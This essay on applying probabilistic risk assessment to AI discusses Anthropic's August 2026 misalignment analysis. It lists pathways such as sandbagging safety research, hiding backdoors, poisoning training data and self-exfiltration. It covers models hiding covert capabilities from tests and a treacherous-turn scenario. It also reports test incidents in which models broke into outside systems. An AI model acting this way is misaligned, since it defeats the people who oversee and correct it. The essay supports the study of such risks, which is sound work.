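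The example also makes the argument about general intelligence thresholds more precise. Suppose the offices add safeguards until they have three, each of which misses 10% of harmful acts. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same act in only 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is capable enough to defeat all three. The overall chance of a miss becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times as high.

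Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the linked failure. A fourth safeguard of the same quality, with the same weakness, would lower the total only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Cutting the chance of a linked failure from 5% to 1% would lower the total to 1.1%. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they usually deal with it by making the safeguards depend on different things.

The view that risk changes in kind at some level of general ability is in effect a claim about that 5%. A model that improved at everything could weaken many barriers in the same month, even if each depended on a different skill, while a model that improved only at hacking might break just one. The analyst can ask how many barriers an all-round better model would weaken, and whether the rest could prevent the harm alone, without deciding whether the model is AGI.

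### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have made estimates like these for decades. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. At a nuclear plant, analysts trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. These estimates show where another safety measure would reduce the risk most.

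*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), applies the method to general-purpose AI and provides a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go systematically through a system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances, so the same analysis covers evidence from tests and evidence about access. They then trace how each aspect could lead to harm, including harm that spreads from one part of society to another. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the results in a report card.

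The written assumptions may be the most useful part. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that one failed assumption can invalidate a whole safety assessment, and that outsiders can't check assumptions nobody has recorded. In the benefits example, a reader who saw "staff check decisions separately from the monitor" could find out whether they do.

The numbers are less dependable, because nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power plant. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour, and the model may fail in a way the diagram does not include.

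Rare harmful acts are especially hard to rule out by testing. If testers watch a system make 1,000 decisions and see no harmful act, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For the five offices, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful acts a year, of which the safeguards would miss 300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need to see about three million decisions with no harmful act. The tests would also have to be realistic enough for the system to behave as it does at work.

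Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is little or no record of failures. If the chance of a harmful act is between one in ten million and one in 100,000, and the safeguards miss between 3% and 30% of cases, the five offices can expect between 0.003 and 3 incidents a year, a thousandfold range. A regulator who tolerates one incident in ten years can't tell from this range whether the system is acceptable.

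Such a range can still help the offices choose between options. Halving the number of decisions halves both ends of the range, and so does a hard limit that would stop half of the incidents. The range also shows that more research would help most on the chance of a harmful act, which accounts for a factor of 100 in the uncertainty, while the safeguards account for only a factor of ten. But widening the bands on the paths the analyst included won't account for a path the analyst left out. For risks that nobody has foreseen, Wisakanto and colleagues can only advise leaving an ample margin.

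### Anthropic's August 2026 analysis of misalignment

Anthropic tried to make such an estimate for its own models in its August Risk Report. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

The analysis starts from a role, as does the threshold in Anthropic's policy that depends on reliance and access. The scenario is that a model with powerful affordances inside an organisation tampers, on its own initiative, with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists the same eight pathways that it used in February.

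| What the model would undermine | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort in general; sabotaging particular projects |
| Future models | Hiding backdoors in code; poisoning training data |
| Control over the model itself | Copying itself out of the company; running inside it without authorisation |
| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

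Anthropic then separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from misalignment it doesn't know about, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is the chance that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

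| Type of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to assess and control them. If the claim is true, Anthropic's not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it, and its monitors would probably catch what there is. If the claim is false, both columns of the table are too optimistic, much as one change could raise two of the numbers in the benefits formula. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail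 too, and it deserves credit for making this dependence easy to find.

The evidence for the claim comes mainly from tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they were doing. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and hide those abilities. METR had raised a related doubt about Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR agreed that the risk was low and considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

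### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this risk very low in February. In April, with Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to low. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It was right to count those incidents, even though they didn't closely match any of the eight pathways, because they were evidence about how well the company understood its models.

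Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk medium. He argues that the total can't be very low, whatever the other parts are, because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers, as low. The dispute is hard to settle because Anthropic doesn't strictly define its ratings. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times as much. If the ratings were given in orders of magnitude, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, readers could at least see how far the estimate had moved.

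Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of pathways is sufficient. If a company has prepared for eight dangers, its success against them isn't a reliable guide to how it would handle a ninth. The analysis covers deliberate sabotage but not honest mistakes or careless work, even though much of the damage in the events leading to the Hugging Face breach was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

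The most serious concern is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists among its own limitations. Mowshowitz's explanation is similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn. A model that understands the consequences of being caught may wait to act until it expects to succeed. Its propensity would then rise at about the time the safeguards stopped working. In the benefits example, a tenfold rise in propensity together with failed safeguards would bring ten incidents a year instead of 0.1. An analyst who estimated propensity and safeguard failure separately, from tests of earlier models, would not see this coming.

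Outsiders could check only part of the analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with that access can judge whether the claims support the conclusion, but they must rely on the company's account of how well a safeguard works. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

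### Safety cases and changes of role

A safety case states an estimate and the reasons for it in a form others can challenge. Its argument is about deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so a safety case for a model in one role doesn't cover the same model in another.

OpenAI's early guidelines for such arguments, published in September 2026, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Including investigations makes sense because an incident tests the assumptions behind the argument, as the incidents in cybersecurity tests did for Anthropic. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make full safety cases as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could study before.

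In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for three stages in a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by very many people. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

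A model's weights may stay the same when it moves to a new deployment, so a company that looked only at capabilities might see no reason for a second review. But the model gains access, tasks and users, and each of these changes a number in the estimate. For example, a finding that the model can't escape from an isolated environment is weak evidence about its risk once staff have connected it to the company's code.

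Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. It first gave Model 2 to a limited set of internal users where controls were better. But according to Mowshowitz, this early review was much shorter than the later one, and most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should come before widespread internal use, since that use may pose the greatest danger. The drawback is that a company learns about a model partly by using it. A gradual start, like Model 2's, is a reasonable compromise if the company has decided beforehand what would make it stop.

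A review at each stage also won't catch a role that grows within a stage. For example, staff might use a model for a million tasks in March and ten million in September without the model moving to a new stage.

### Common errors

An analyst can easily count one safeguard twice. The estimate for the five offices assumed that staff check decisions separately from the monitor. Suppose staff check only the decisions that the monitor flags. The monitor flags 80% of harmful acts and staff recognise half of those, so together they catch 40% and miss 60%. The offices should then expect 0.6 incidents a year, six times the original estimate, even though neither detection rate has changed.

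*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article on the August report, describes a real case of linked safeguards at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier for biological risks did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people used that system, in about 133 million conversations. A single setting, meant for internal testing, had turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the records that would have shown them, although a diagram would have shown these as two protections. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations it had kept, and staff read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. The February Risk Report had not covered the contractor system, so the list of roles was also incomplete.

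Another common error is to treat an absence of alarms as evidence of safety when a problem might well not have set one off. Even with working safeguards, the five offices expect only 0.9 caught cases a year, so they have about a 41% chance of a year with none. If the model can defeat the safeguards, a year without alarms is certain. An analyst who began with a 10% suspicion that it can should raise that to about 21% after such a year, assuming that the one-in-a-million rate is right. If the rate is also in doubt, the absence of alarms may instead mean that the system misbehaves less often than expected. The offices could find out more by planting altered records and checking whether the monitor and the staff catch them.

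How much a search finds also depends on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude could have had internet access by mistake. The scan found three break-ins to other organisations' systems but missed some relevant records, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. The second search is much better evidence that there are no more such cases, mainly because it covered many kinds of records that nobody had suspected. The four break-ins were also not independent, because they all happened in tests from the same outside partner, where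 a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

The third error is to leave an estimate unchanged after a role has grown. Growth can weaken the safeguards as well as add tasks. If the system spreads to fifty offices and the number of staff who check its decisions stays the same, the share of decisions they can check falls to a tenth of what it was. They will then catch about 5% of the harmful acts that the monitor misses, instead of 50%. Together, the monitor and the staff will miss 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, of harmful acts, and the offices should expect 1.9 incidents a year, nearly twice the number we would get by multiplying the old estimate by ten.

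The offices can avoid this by writing the assumed number of decisions and the number of checkers at the top of the estimate, along with the changes that would require a new estimate. A threefold rise in decisions would be a sensible threshold, since that is about half an order of magnitude. It would also be sensible to require a new estimate after any new permission, such as authority to approve emergency payments, even if the number of decisions stayed the same.
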